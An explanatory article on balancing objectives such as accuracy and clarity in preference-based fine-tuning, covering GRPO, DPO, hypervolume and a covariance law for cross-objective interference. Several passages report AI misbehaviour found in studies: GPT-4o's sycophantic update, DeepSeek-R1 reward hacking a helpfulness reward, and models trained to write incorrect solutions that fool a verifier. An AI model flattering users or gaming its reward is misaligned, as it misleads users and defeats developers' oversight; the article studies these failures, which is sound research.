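# Balancing competing objectives in preference-based fine-tuning: fixed and dynamic reward weights

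## How preference-based fine-tuning turns several aims into one score

Preference-based fine-tuning comes late in the training of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate examples of good answers. The model generates its own answers, and people, other models or short programs grade them. Developers then adjust the model so that highly graded answers become more likely.

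Most developers want an answer to have more than one quality, and each quality they train for is an objective. For an assistant that explains mathematics, two obvious objectives are accuracy (whether the answer is correct) and clarity (how easily the intended reader can follow it). Developers usually multiply the grade on each objective by a weight, add the results and train the model on the total. With this procedure, some objectives often keep improving during training while others get worse. Lu and Jiang (2026) describe this pattern in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* and call it cross-objective interference.

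In a simple example, a model is asked what a coat cost before a 20% discount brought the price down to 60 euros. The correct price is 75 euros, and the model samples four answers. Answer A reaches 75 in one dense line of algebra. Answer B also reaches 75 and shows its working, but skips a step. Answer C explains every step in plain words but arrives at 72, because it adds 20% back onto the reduced price. Answer D makes the same mistake and is hard to follow. One grader scores accuracy, giving 1 for the correct price and 0 for a wrong one. Another scores clarity from 0 to 1 and gives the four answers 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2 respectively. A reward is the score a grader gives one answer on one objective. The four answers form a rollout group, the set of answers to one prompt that training compares with each other.

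### Where the rewards come from

Many rewards come from a learned reward model, a network that developers train on human comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard assumption behind this step, the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to the gap between two hidden rewards:

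$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

A lead of one point means annotators pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means they pick it about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding rewards that make the recorded choices likely. The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, and a reward of zero has no special meaning.

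Scoring by rule takes fewer resources when a program can check the answer. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give two main cases, a final answer that matches the known solution and code that passes its tests. Researchers have also applied rules to less clear-cut qualities. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, scored mathematical answers on accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Heuristic rules gave each quality a 0 or 1, and an answer counted as clear if it showed a step-by-step solution. Many experiments on "clarity" likewise measure only the form of an answer and don't test whether a reader could follow the steps.

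The third source is an AI grader, a language model that evaluates the answer against a written rubric and returns a score or a preference. It can measure clarity more fully than a formatting rule can, but the grader's mistakes become part of the reward.

### The weighted sum

With weights $w_{acc}$ and $w_{cla}$, the total for an answer is

$$s = w_{acc}\, r_{acc} + w_{cla}\, r_{cla}$$

This is the weighted sum, also called linear scalarization. Developers set fixed weights before training and never change them. Lu and colleagues used three fixed settings as baselines, with weights for accuracy, conciseness, and clarity of 0.5, 0.25, and 0.25 (accuracy-focused), one third each (balanced), and 0.25, 0.375, and 0.375 (efficiency-focused). Dynamic weights change by a rule, either during training or from one prompt to the next. The rule may use the rewards themselves or, as *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026)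 describes, loss or gradient information that arrives during training.

With equal weights, the four answers about the coat score 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Answer A (correct but hard to read) and answer C (clear but wrong) differ by only 0.1. In the basic procedure, every later step uses only this total, which doesn't show why an answer earned its score.

### From a score to a change in the model

Researchers call the model a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training should raise the average total of the answers the policy produces. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters:

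$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, s(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

For each sampled answer, the training program computes the parameter change that would make the answer more probable and applies that change in proportion to the score. Lu and colleagues point out that this update is linear in the reward weights, so the gradient of the weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the gradients that accuracy and clarity would each produce alone. Some remedies for interference therefore adjust the rewards, while others adjust only the gradients.

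Raw scores make a poor signal. All four totals in the example are positive, so even the muddled wrong answer D would receive a push upwards. What matters is how an answer compares with the alternatives, and this comparison is the advantage. Older methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train an extra network to estimate what score to expect. GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, drops that network and uses the rollout group as the yardstick. For a group of $G$ answers with totals $s_1, \dots, s_G$,

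$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s_1, \dots, s_G)}{\text{std}(s_1, \dots, s_G)}$$

The table applies the formula to the coat example under two sets of fixed weights. The standard deviation is calculated by dividing by four. Some implementations divide by three instead, which shrinks all the advantages by the same factor.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Total at 0.5 / 0.5 | Advantage | Total at 0.3 / 0.7 | Advantage |
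|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, dense | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | +0.39 | 0.44 | −0.25 |
| B: correct, fairly clear | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | +1.18 | 0.72 | +0.93 |
| C: wrong, very clear | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.70 | +0.85 |
| D: wrong, muddled | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −1.57 | 0.14 | −1.53 |

Under equal weights, training reinforces both correct answers and has no effect on C. With the same rewards but a weight of 0.7 on clarity, training makes the clear but wrong answer more probable and the dense but correct one less probable.

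GRPO gives every token (word or word fragment) in an answer the same advantage and then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled the answer. Because of clipping, the objective stops increasing when updates on one batch of samples push this ratio beyond a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2.

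Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects. If all four answers get the same total, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that prompts the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong have a small standard deviation and so produce larger advantages. With a single 0-or-1 reward, a correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 if it is the only correct one among four, and 1.00 if two are correct. With several rewards, the result also depends on whether they are normalized before or after they are added. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding them.

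### The penalty for drifting

The last term of the GRPO objective penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current model has moved from a reference model, usually the one training started from. To calculate it, we sample answers from the current model, divide each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the reference, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. A learned reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those it trained on, and without the penalty the model can end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

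They also state that the ideal policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{s/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives the clear but wrong answer C ten times as often as the correct answer B. With equal weights, B scores 0.3 points higher than C. At $\beta = 0.1$, that lead multiplies the odds of B against C by about 20, so B ends up twice as common as C. At $\beta = 0.5$, it multiplies them by only 1.8, so C remains more than five times as common. The same weights can therefore make either answer more common, depending on $\beta$ and the starting model's probabilities.

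Some recent recipes leave the penalty out. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to make exploration easier, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it in a set-up where a rule-based verifier supplies the reward. When a program checks the answer against a known solution, there is little reason to worry about an unreliable reward model, but the problem returns if one of the rewards is only a rough measure of clarity.

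### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same penalized objective but uses neither a separate reward model nor newly sampled answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the objective's optimal policy so that the policy defines a reward, equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model. Putting this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can compute directly from stored pairs of answers. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly.

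If annotators gave one overall verdict per pair, they have already weighed clarity against accuracy, so there are no weights to set during training. If they gave a separate verdict for each objective, the objectives must be weighted during training. *MGDA-Decoupled* computes one DPO loss per objective and combines the losses with mixing coefficients, which serve the same purpose as reward weights.

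### Pareto fronts and hypervolume

Trained models can be compared on two objectives by plotting each one's average accuracy (across) against its average clarity (up). Suppose five models are at P (0.9, 0.3), Q (0.8, 0.6), R (0.5, 0.8), S (0.6, 0.5) and T (0.4, 0.7). One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Q dominates S, and R dominates T. No other model in the set dominates P, Q or R, so these three form its Pareto front. Moving from one of them to another improves one objective and worsens the other.

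Hypervolume condenses a front into one number, the size of the region it dominates, measured from a reference point. With two objectives this is an area. From the reference point (0, 0), the region under the front splits into three upright strips:

- accuracy 0 to 0.5, where R sets the height: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- accuracy 0.5 to 0.8, where Q sets the height: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- accuracy 0.8 to 0.9, where P sets the height: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

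The hypervolume is 0.61. S and T add nothing because they lie inside the region. Removing Q would cut the total to 0.52, so Q's hypervolume contribution is 0.09. R's is 0.10, the largest of the three, even though R is wrong half the time, because hypervolume counts area equally wherever it lies. The ranking also depends partly on the reference point. Moving it to (0.4, 0.2) shrinks R's contribution to 0.02 but leaves Q's at 0.09.

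### The wanted trade-off and the way to reach it

Which of P, Q and R is best depends on what the model is for. A service that gives drug dosages might accept P's difficult prose for the extra accuracy, and a homework tutor would probably take Q. People have to make this choice, because measuring the five models isn't enough to settle it. How to train a model that reaches the chosen point is a separate, technical question.

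Weights make the two easy to confuse because they appear in both. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) treats a weight vector as a statement of preference, a set of non-negative numbers that sum to one and define what the best model would be. Applied to the finished models above, equal weights select Q, weights of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for clarity select P, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 select R. (On some fronts there are points that no weights select.) During training, however, the same numbers control the size of each push, and they may not produce the intended balance. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. A team that wants accuracy to count twice as much as clarity may have to train with a ratio far more lopsided than two to one.

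Lu and colleagues use different methods depending on whether users have stated their preferences. When users have, the method keeps the stated weights fixed and multiplies the whole reward by a factor that grows with the hypervolume a new checkpoint adds. When they haven't, a different rule adjusts the weights according to the gradients. In one run that began with equal weights, the weight on conciseness soon settled near 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. No one had asked for that weighting, and even when a rule steers training well, users may not want the result.

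Researchers sort the remedies in different ways. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, separates reward decomposition, multi-objective reinforcement learning, constraints and variants of DPO, while Lu and Jiang divide the nine algorithms they compare into five that combine rewards and four that combine gradients. Sorted by what each one changes in the procedure above, the main families are these:

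- Normalization rescales the rewards, so that a weight depends less on the units and spread of each grader's scores.
- Conditions and constraints put one objective first, either through a conditioned reward, which pays for clarity only if accuracy has reached a threshold, or through a multiplier, a weight that rises while the model violates a constraint and falls once the model meets it.
- Statistics-based weighting changes the weights during training in response to quantities such as recent progress on each objective.
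- Learned weighting computes the weights from the objectives' gradients, or tunes them towards an outer goal such as performance on held-out data (meta-learning).
- Pareto-style methods look for updates that improve all objectives together, or produce a range of models, or one adjustable model, that covers many trade-offs.

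## Where clarity and accuracy come apart in the reward signals

All of these remedies start from rewards that graders have already given, and clarity and accuracy can conflict in those rewards before training begins. There are three possible causes. In a real conflict, the most accurate answer is harder to read than a simpler, less accurate one. In a measurement conflict, the accuracy grader gives wrong answers high scores because they are fluent, confident or agreeable. In a proxy conflict, the clarity reward checks only the form of an answer. The interference that Lu and Jiang describe arises later, during training.

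### Answers that are truer and harder to read

Suppose a user asks when water boils. "Water boils at one hundred degrees" is easy to read, but it is wrong for someone cooking at high altitude. "Water boils at one hundred degrees at sea level, and at a lower temperature in the mountains, where the air pressure is lower" is more accurate but takes more effort to read.

Changing the weights can settle a real conflict between clarity and accuracy. If the graders give the short answer 0.7 for accuracy and 1.0 for clarity, and the qualified answer 1.0 and 0.8, the qualified answer scores higher overall whenever accuracy has more than 40% of the weight. No weighting makes either answer the best on both objectives, but developers can use the weights to choose which one to favour.

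It is hard to tell from the task alone how often clarity and accuracy actually conflict. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on one reward at a time and measured the KL divergence between the resulting models. The accuracy-only and clarity-only models stayed close to each other throughout training, while the conciseness-only model moved steadily away from both. They concluded that accuracy and clarity reinforce each other. That may be true of their set-up, but low divergence could also mean that neither model changed much. On two other models of similar size, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that shortening answers consistently reduced accuracy. They suspect that pretraining left little room for improvement or that the models lacked the capacity to learn some of the objectives.

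The Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar problem with reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company's first such model, R1-Zero, became very good at mathematics through reinforcement learning, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek introduced a language-consistency reward, which is the proportion of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. A 400-word text with 20 words in another language scores 0.95. DeepSeek added this score directly to the other rewards.

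DeepSeek tested the effect of the language-consistency reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency held steady with the reward but declined over training without it. Mathematical performance was comparable in both runs, while coding performance was slightly worse with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer text in one language. One comparison on one small model is weak evidence that making reasoning readable must reduce accuracy.

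An early version of R1 shows a larger drop in accuracy, which later training reversed. DeepSeek fine-tuned this version on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It scored 71.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero, but its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination was 59.0%, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the lower mathematics score to the small number of examples. The score rose to 74.0% after a round of reinforcement learning, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. The later stages also added other data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of readability, but they show that a model can regain accuracy after learning a more readable style.

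A change of style can also make a model less accurate when nothing in the question requires a trade-off. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the model's side of real conversations in a warmer tone, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models to imitate the result. The training set held 1,617 conversations, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They then asked each model 1,625 questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

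Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Warm answers were shorter, but after adjusting for length the average increase was still 6.99 points. This training used no reward, so a biased grader can't explain the result. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people writing warmly tend to avoid contradicting each other, and that a model trained on human text learns the two habits together.

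The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a "cold" style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across the test conditions, changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold style is closer to clear writing than the warm style is, so these results give little reason to think that training for plain, direct writing makes a model less accurate. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so an accuracy reward that checked only mathematical answers would not have detected their loss of accuracy on other tasks.

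### Graders that score fluency as correctness

In the coat example, answer C explains every step in plain words but arrives at the wrong price, 72 euros. A program that compares the result with the known price gives it 0 for accuracy. A hurried annotator, or a language model with no reference solution, might give it 1 because the explanation is convincing. Answer C then has full marks on both objectives, so its total is 1.0 under any weights that add up to one. Answer B, which is correct but has a clarity score of 0.6, scores lower unless clarity has zero weight, in which case the two tie.

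Giving accuracy more weight can compensate for a grader that is only partly misled. If the grader gives C 0.7 for accuracy, B wins once accuracy has more than 57% of the weight, compared with 29% under a correct grader. This works only if the grader still scores correct answers above wrong ones. It also makes clarity count for less on every other prompt, including those the grader scores correctly.

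In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) presented early evidence of this bias in people. They had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and asked annotators to mark the errors. Annotators tended to see fewer factual errors in assertive answers. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

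OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT in April 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI acknowledges that this feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

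Adding a reward can have this effect even if the existing weights stay the same. A primary reward with a weight of 1 has all of the total weight on its own, but only four-fifths of it after a new reward with a weight of 0.25 is added. If OpenAI's account is right, a smaller weight on the feedback reward would probably have helped, because the primary reward still counted against flattery. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI didn't report testing the feedback reward by itself.

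OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Most offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but asking users whether they liked the answers repeated the bias of the reward. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

DeepSeek tried to limit grader bias when it built the helpfulness reward for R1. Its older model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled so that position wouldn't matter. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure that preferred and rejected answers were similar in length across the whole set, which left 66,000 pairs for training the reward model. Even so, *DeepSeek-R1* reports a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest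 site, fell. DeepSeek attributes this to reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited flaws in the reward without giving people what they wanted. It therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, which limited how long the model could exploit the flaws but didn't remove them.

### Rewards that check only form

Lu and colleagues used a clarity rule that looks for step words such as "first", "second" and "third". One answer to the coat question might be: "First, look at the price. Second, undo the discount. Third, the coat cost 75 euros." It is correct and contains the step words, so it could score 1 on both objectives, but it wouldn't teach a pupil how to undo a discount. Another answer might be: "The 60 euros are 80% of the old price, so 10% of it is 7.50 euros and all of it is 75." This one explains the method but has no step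 words, so a rule that looked only for those words would give it 0 for clarity.

No weighting can rank the real explanation above the empty one. The two answers tie if clarity has no weight, and otherwise the empty one wins. Lowering the weight on clarity reduces the empty answer's advantage, but developers need a different reward to train the model to explain.

The rule is also easy to satisfy. In the nine fixed-weight runs that Lu and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B, average clarity was at least 0.935 out of 1. Because nearly every answer passes, the measure can't separate good explanations from mediocre ones.

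Accuracy rewards can have the same defect and make answers less clear. Mathematical problems usually have one result to check, but a long factual answer contains many claims. Rewarding only the share of true claims would encourage a model to make one safe claim and stop, so developers may also reward detail. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested several combinations on six benchmarks and compared the trained model's answers with those of the model it started from:

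- With a factuality reward alone, the trained model won 43.5% of comparisons, and some of its facts had little bearing on the question.
- Adding a reward for detail raised both the share of correct claims and the amount of detail, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The model was padding its answers with general statements that were true but beside the point.
- Combining factuality with a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%, and the share of correct claims was 23.1 points higher than before training.

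In another run with a much heavier weight on detail, the model made 88% more factual claims than the original, and its win rate dropped to 45.7%. Changing the weights had a large effect, but the researchers controlled the padding only after adding a reward that could detect irrelevance.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retested several published methods and found that the problem persists. About two fifths of long answers contained filler, meaning true but irrelevant claims, and this held for every method that gives long answers. One of the rewards tested, FactGRPO, has a relevance term, but its factuality term outweighs it so much that the total reward rises with the number of filler claims. Reweighting might help here, since relevance already has its own score.

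The retest also found that most of KnowRL's reward didn't work on free-form questions. The reward is the sum of a format term, a verdict term and a factuality term, and only the verdict term still provided a signal. The model never produced the tags that the format term checks for, and the factuality term looks up Wikipedia pages by title, but the questions didn't come with titles. Increasing the weights on these two terms would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels any reward that is the same for every answer in a rollout group.

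### How researchers measure clarity

Readability formulas are the cheapest measure. The best known, Flesch Reading Ease, gives higher scores to easier texts:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

The short answer about boiling water scores about 74 and the qualified one about 58. The lower score reflects the extra reading effort, but the formula doesn't measure meaning. "Water boils at five hundred degrees" also scores 74, and so does the short answer with its words in reverse order. *ALaRM* (2024), which presents a method for training on several rewards, considered a readability score from the software package Textstat but used a grammar checker instead, because the checker was more consistent and had better win rates in pairwise comparisons.

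A rule can target a particular fault, as DeepSeek's did with mixed languages, but it misses other faults. For example, a proof written entirely in English gets the full reward for language consistency even if readers can't understand it.

AI graders can take meaning into account, but their scores depend heavily on the rubric. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) uses a rubric to judge explanations of image classifications. Its definition of comprehensibility rules out "unnecessary complexity", but its five levels run from "highly complex" to "no complexity" and don't distinguish necessary complexity from unnecessary. A grader that applied the levels literally would give a lower score to the answer that mentions mountains. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method for making long answers more factual, has no separate clarity rubric. It uses a general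 preference model to keep answers readable and adds a length penalty. A preference model scores overall appeal, so any bias it has toward confident or agreeable answers also affects the readability score.

*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) includes a user study in which participants rated models' written reasoning on clarity, ease of following, and other criteria. The researchers also gave the same reasoning to other models and recorded whether those models reached the right answer and whether they agreed with each other. Participants' ratings rose with both measures, but agreement between models predicted the ratings better than correctness did. Reasoning can reliably lead readers to the same wrong answer, so a high clarity rating from people is limited evidence of accuracy.

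Comprehension tests fit the definition of clarity most closely because they check what readers understood. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested a tool that explains the inner workings of language models to non-specialists. Eighteen computer science students rated its pages for visual clarity and ease of use, then answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Students with more experience of language models didn't score significantly higher (the correlation was 0.30), and the researchers took this as a sign that the tool helps beginners. But with 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage for experienced students.

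Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested whether people with limited time could tell if solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. Training a model only for correct final answers could make its solutions harder to check, which fits what DeepSeek saw in R1-Zero the following year. The researchers then trained the model to write correct solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, would accept. As this training went on, people became better at judging the model's solutions but worse at judging those from a second model, which the researchers had trained to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept.

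Tests on human readers are too slow to use as the reward. R1, for example, produced 512 answers at every training step in its first stage of reinforcement learning. Developers can instead test readers on a small sample of answers and compare the results with a faster grader's scores. If readers fail questions about answers that the grader scored as clear, developers should replace or retrain the grader before they adjust its weight.

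## Why the easier objective wins when rewards are summed

Interference can occur even when every grader scores every answer correctly. Training raises the weighted sum of the rewards, where a gain in clarity can outweigh a loss of accuracy. Lu and Jiang derived a condition that determines whether one small update raises or lowers a given objective.

Lu and Jiang count an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak and at least one other objective improves after that point. The fall must exceed both the usual fluctuation between measurements and 15% of the range the objective covered during the run. An objective can therefore suffer interference and still finish well above where it started. They picked 15% after comparing their own runs. Models trained on accuracy alone had lost at most 11% of their accuracy range, while jointly trained models had lost between 23% and 45%.

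### The covariance law

The derivation starts with one prompt and an idealized update that can change the probability of each answer independently. If $p$ is the current policy and $s$ the weighted sum, the update chooses the new distribution $q$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[s] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how far the policy may move. This is the same trade-off as in the penalty for drifting, except that the reference is the current model and $1/\eta$ takes the place of $\beta$. The solution therefore has the same form, known as an exponential tilt:

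$$p^{+}(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{\eta s(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p}[e^{\eta s}]}$$

For a small step, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1 + \eta s$, and the denominator is close to $1 + \eta \bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average total under the current policy. Dividing one by the other gives

$$p^{+}(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\big]$$

Answers with above-average totals become more common, in proportion to their lead. To find the new average of the reward $r_m$ for objective $m$, we multiply each answer's reward by its new probability and add up the results. The change from the old average is

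$$\mathbb{E}_{p^{+}}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[r_m] \approx \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_p[r_m s] - \mathbb{E}_p[r_m]\,\bar{s}\big) = \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

Averaging this over prompts gives the covariance law. A small enough update improves an objective if the model's answers with higher total reward also tend to have higher reward on that objective, and worsens it if the covariance is negative. The approximation error shrinks with the square of $\eta$.

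For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per objective:

$$\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j w_j\, \text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

The term for $j = m$ is the objective's weight times the variance of its own reward, which is never negative. Each other term is negative when answers that do well on that term's objective tend to do badly on this one. If the other terms together are negative and outweigh the objective's own term, the objective falls.

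GRPO and PPO also clip their updates, which removes some of the terms from the gradient. Lu and Jiang prove that an objective still doesn't get worse if the removed part is small compared with the improvement the unclipped update would have made. Clipping made little difference in their experiments on mathematical problems, where they found interference in 19 of 30 runs without clipping and in 21 of 30 with GRPO.

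### Four answers, three rewards

Suppose a model gives the four answers below equally often, and graders score each one for accuracy, clarity and conciseness.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.48 / 0.26 / 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: correct, unclear, long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 2: wrong, clear, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
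| 3: wrong, clear, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4: wrong, unclear, short | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.445 |

The accuracy reward has a variance of 0.1875. Its covariance is −0.125 with clarity and −0.1875 with conciseness, because the only correct answer is neither clear nor short. With equal weights,

$$\text{Cov}(r_{acc}, s) = \frac{0.1875 - 0.125 - 0.1875}{3} \approx -0.042$$

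The same calculation gives about +0.083 for clarity and +0.042 for conciseness, so the update improves both and makes accuracy worse. The approximation is close even for a fairly large step. At $\eta = 1$, it gives a new accuracy of 0.208, compared with 0.209 from the exact tilt.

If accuracy has weight $w$ and the other two objectives split the rest equally, the covariance is $0.1875w - 0.3125(1-w)/2$. This is zero at $w = 5/11$, or about 0.455. Above that weight, the next update improves accuracy.

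Later updates may still reduce accuracy, because the covariance depends on how often the model gives each answer. At an accuracy weight of 0.48, the correct answer scores 0.48, slightly above the average of 0.445, so accuracy rises at first. But as training makes answer 4, which scores only 0.26, rarer, the average rises. Once answers 2 and 3 together are more than 5.5 times as common as answer 4, the average exceeds 0.48 and the covariance becomes negative. With small steps and fixed weights, accuracy climbs from 0.25 to about 0.27 and then declines towards zero.

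Lu and Jiang use a simpler two-answer case to show why such a decline continues. Each update multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by $e^{\eta d}$, where $d$ is its lead in total score. With repeated updates, even a small lead drives the other answer's probability toward zero. In the four-answer example, the correct answer avoids this only if accuracy has more than half of the weight, because only then does it have the highest total score. A weight between 0.455 and 0.5 gives only a temporary gain.

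### Training on one objective at a time

Accuracy can also fall during reinforcement learning on a single reward. To separate that instability from the effect of combining objectives, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on accuracy, clarity and conciseness separately, and on all three with equal weights. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and kept 100 for testing. A response counted as accurate if its final answer was correct, clear if it had a final answer and visible structure, such as two list items or two step words, and concise if it was shorter than the average of all responses sampled so far in training. The figures below are averages over three runs of 315 steps.

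| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final clarity | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Joint training lowered final accuracy by about 0.18. Roughly half of that comes from a lower peak (0.50 instead of 0.59) and the rest from a larger fall afterwards. The gap was much smaller early in training, with accuracy between steps 20 and 40 averaging 0.47 in the joint runs and 0.51 in the accuracy-only runs. Instability alone can't explain the result, because accuracy fell less than half as far from its peak in the accuracy-only runs.

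Clarity is probably not the main cause. Training on accuracy alone raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89, so on this measure the two objectives mostly improved together. The joint runs differ far more from the accuracy-only run in length, with answers less than a quarter as long, and a model limited to 113 tokens has little room to work through a hard problem. The conciseness rule also keeps pushing answers to get shorter, because its length threshold falls as they do. A run on accuracy and clarity without conciseness would test this explanation, but Lu and Jiang don't report one.

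Shortening did similar damage on two other tasks. Both results come from single runs of the instruction-tuned version of the same model, again with equal weights:

- On MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, the rewards were for passing the tests and for conciseness. The pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19.
- On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, the model also had rewards for coverage and faithfulness. Coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, while faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794.

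The XSum rewards make this outcome likely. Coverage and faithfulness both use the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's summary and a reference summary. Coverage is the length of that series as a share of the reference, and faithfulness is its length as a share of the model's summary. A summary made of four words taken in order from a 20-word reference scores 1 for faithfulness and 0.2 for coverage. It also counts as concise, so the model can do well on two of the three rewards by writing only a few words.

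### Declines that the covariance doesn't reveal

Lu and Jiang measured the covariances during training to see whether they predicted declines on the test set. The clearest case was IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. They scored helpfulness by word count, up to 150 words. Its covariance with the total reward was negative on about 42% of training prompts, a far larger share than for any other objective in that run, and helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value while instruction-following improved by 0.19. However, the 0.04 loss barely exceeds the variation between runs (0.03), and the average covariance was slightly above zero.

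Covariance did not predict the larger declines. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was negative on almost none of the training prompts. The MBPP pass rate and XSum coverage also fell despite positive average covariances. The opposite error occurred on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where helpfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.72 despite a very slightly negative average covariance.

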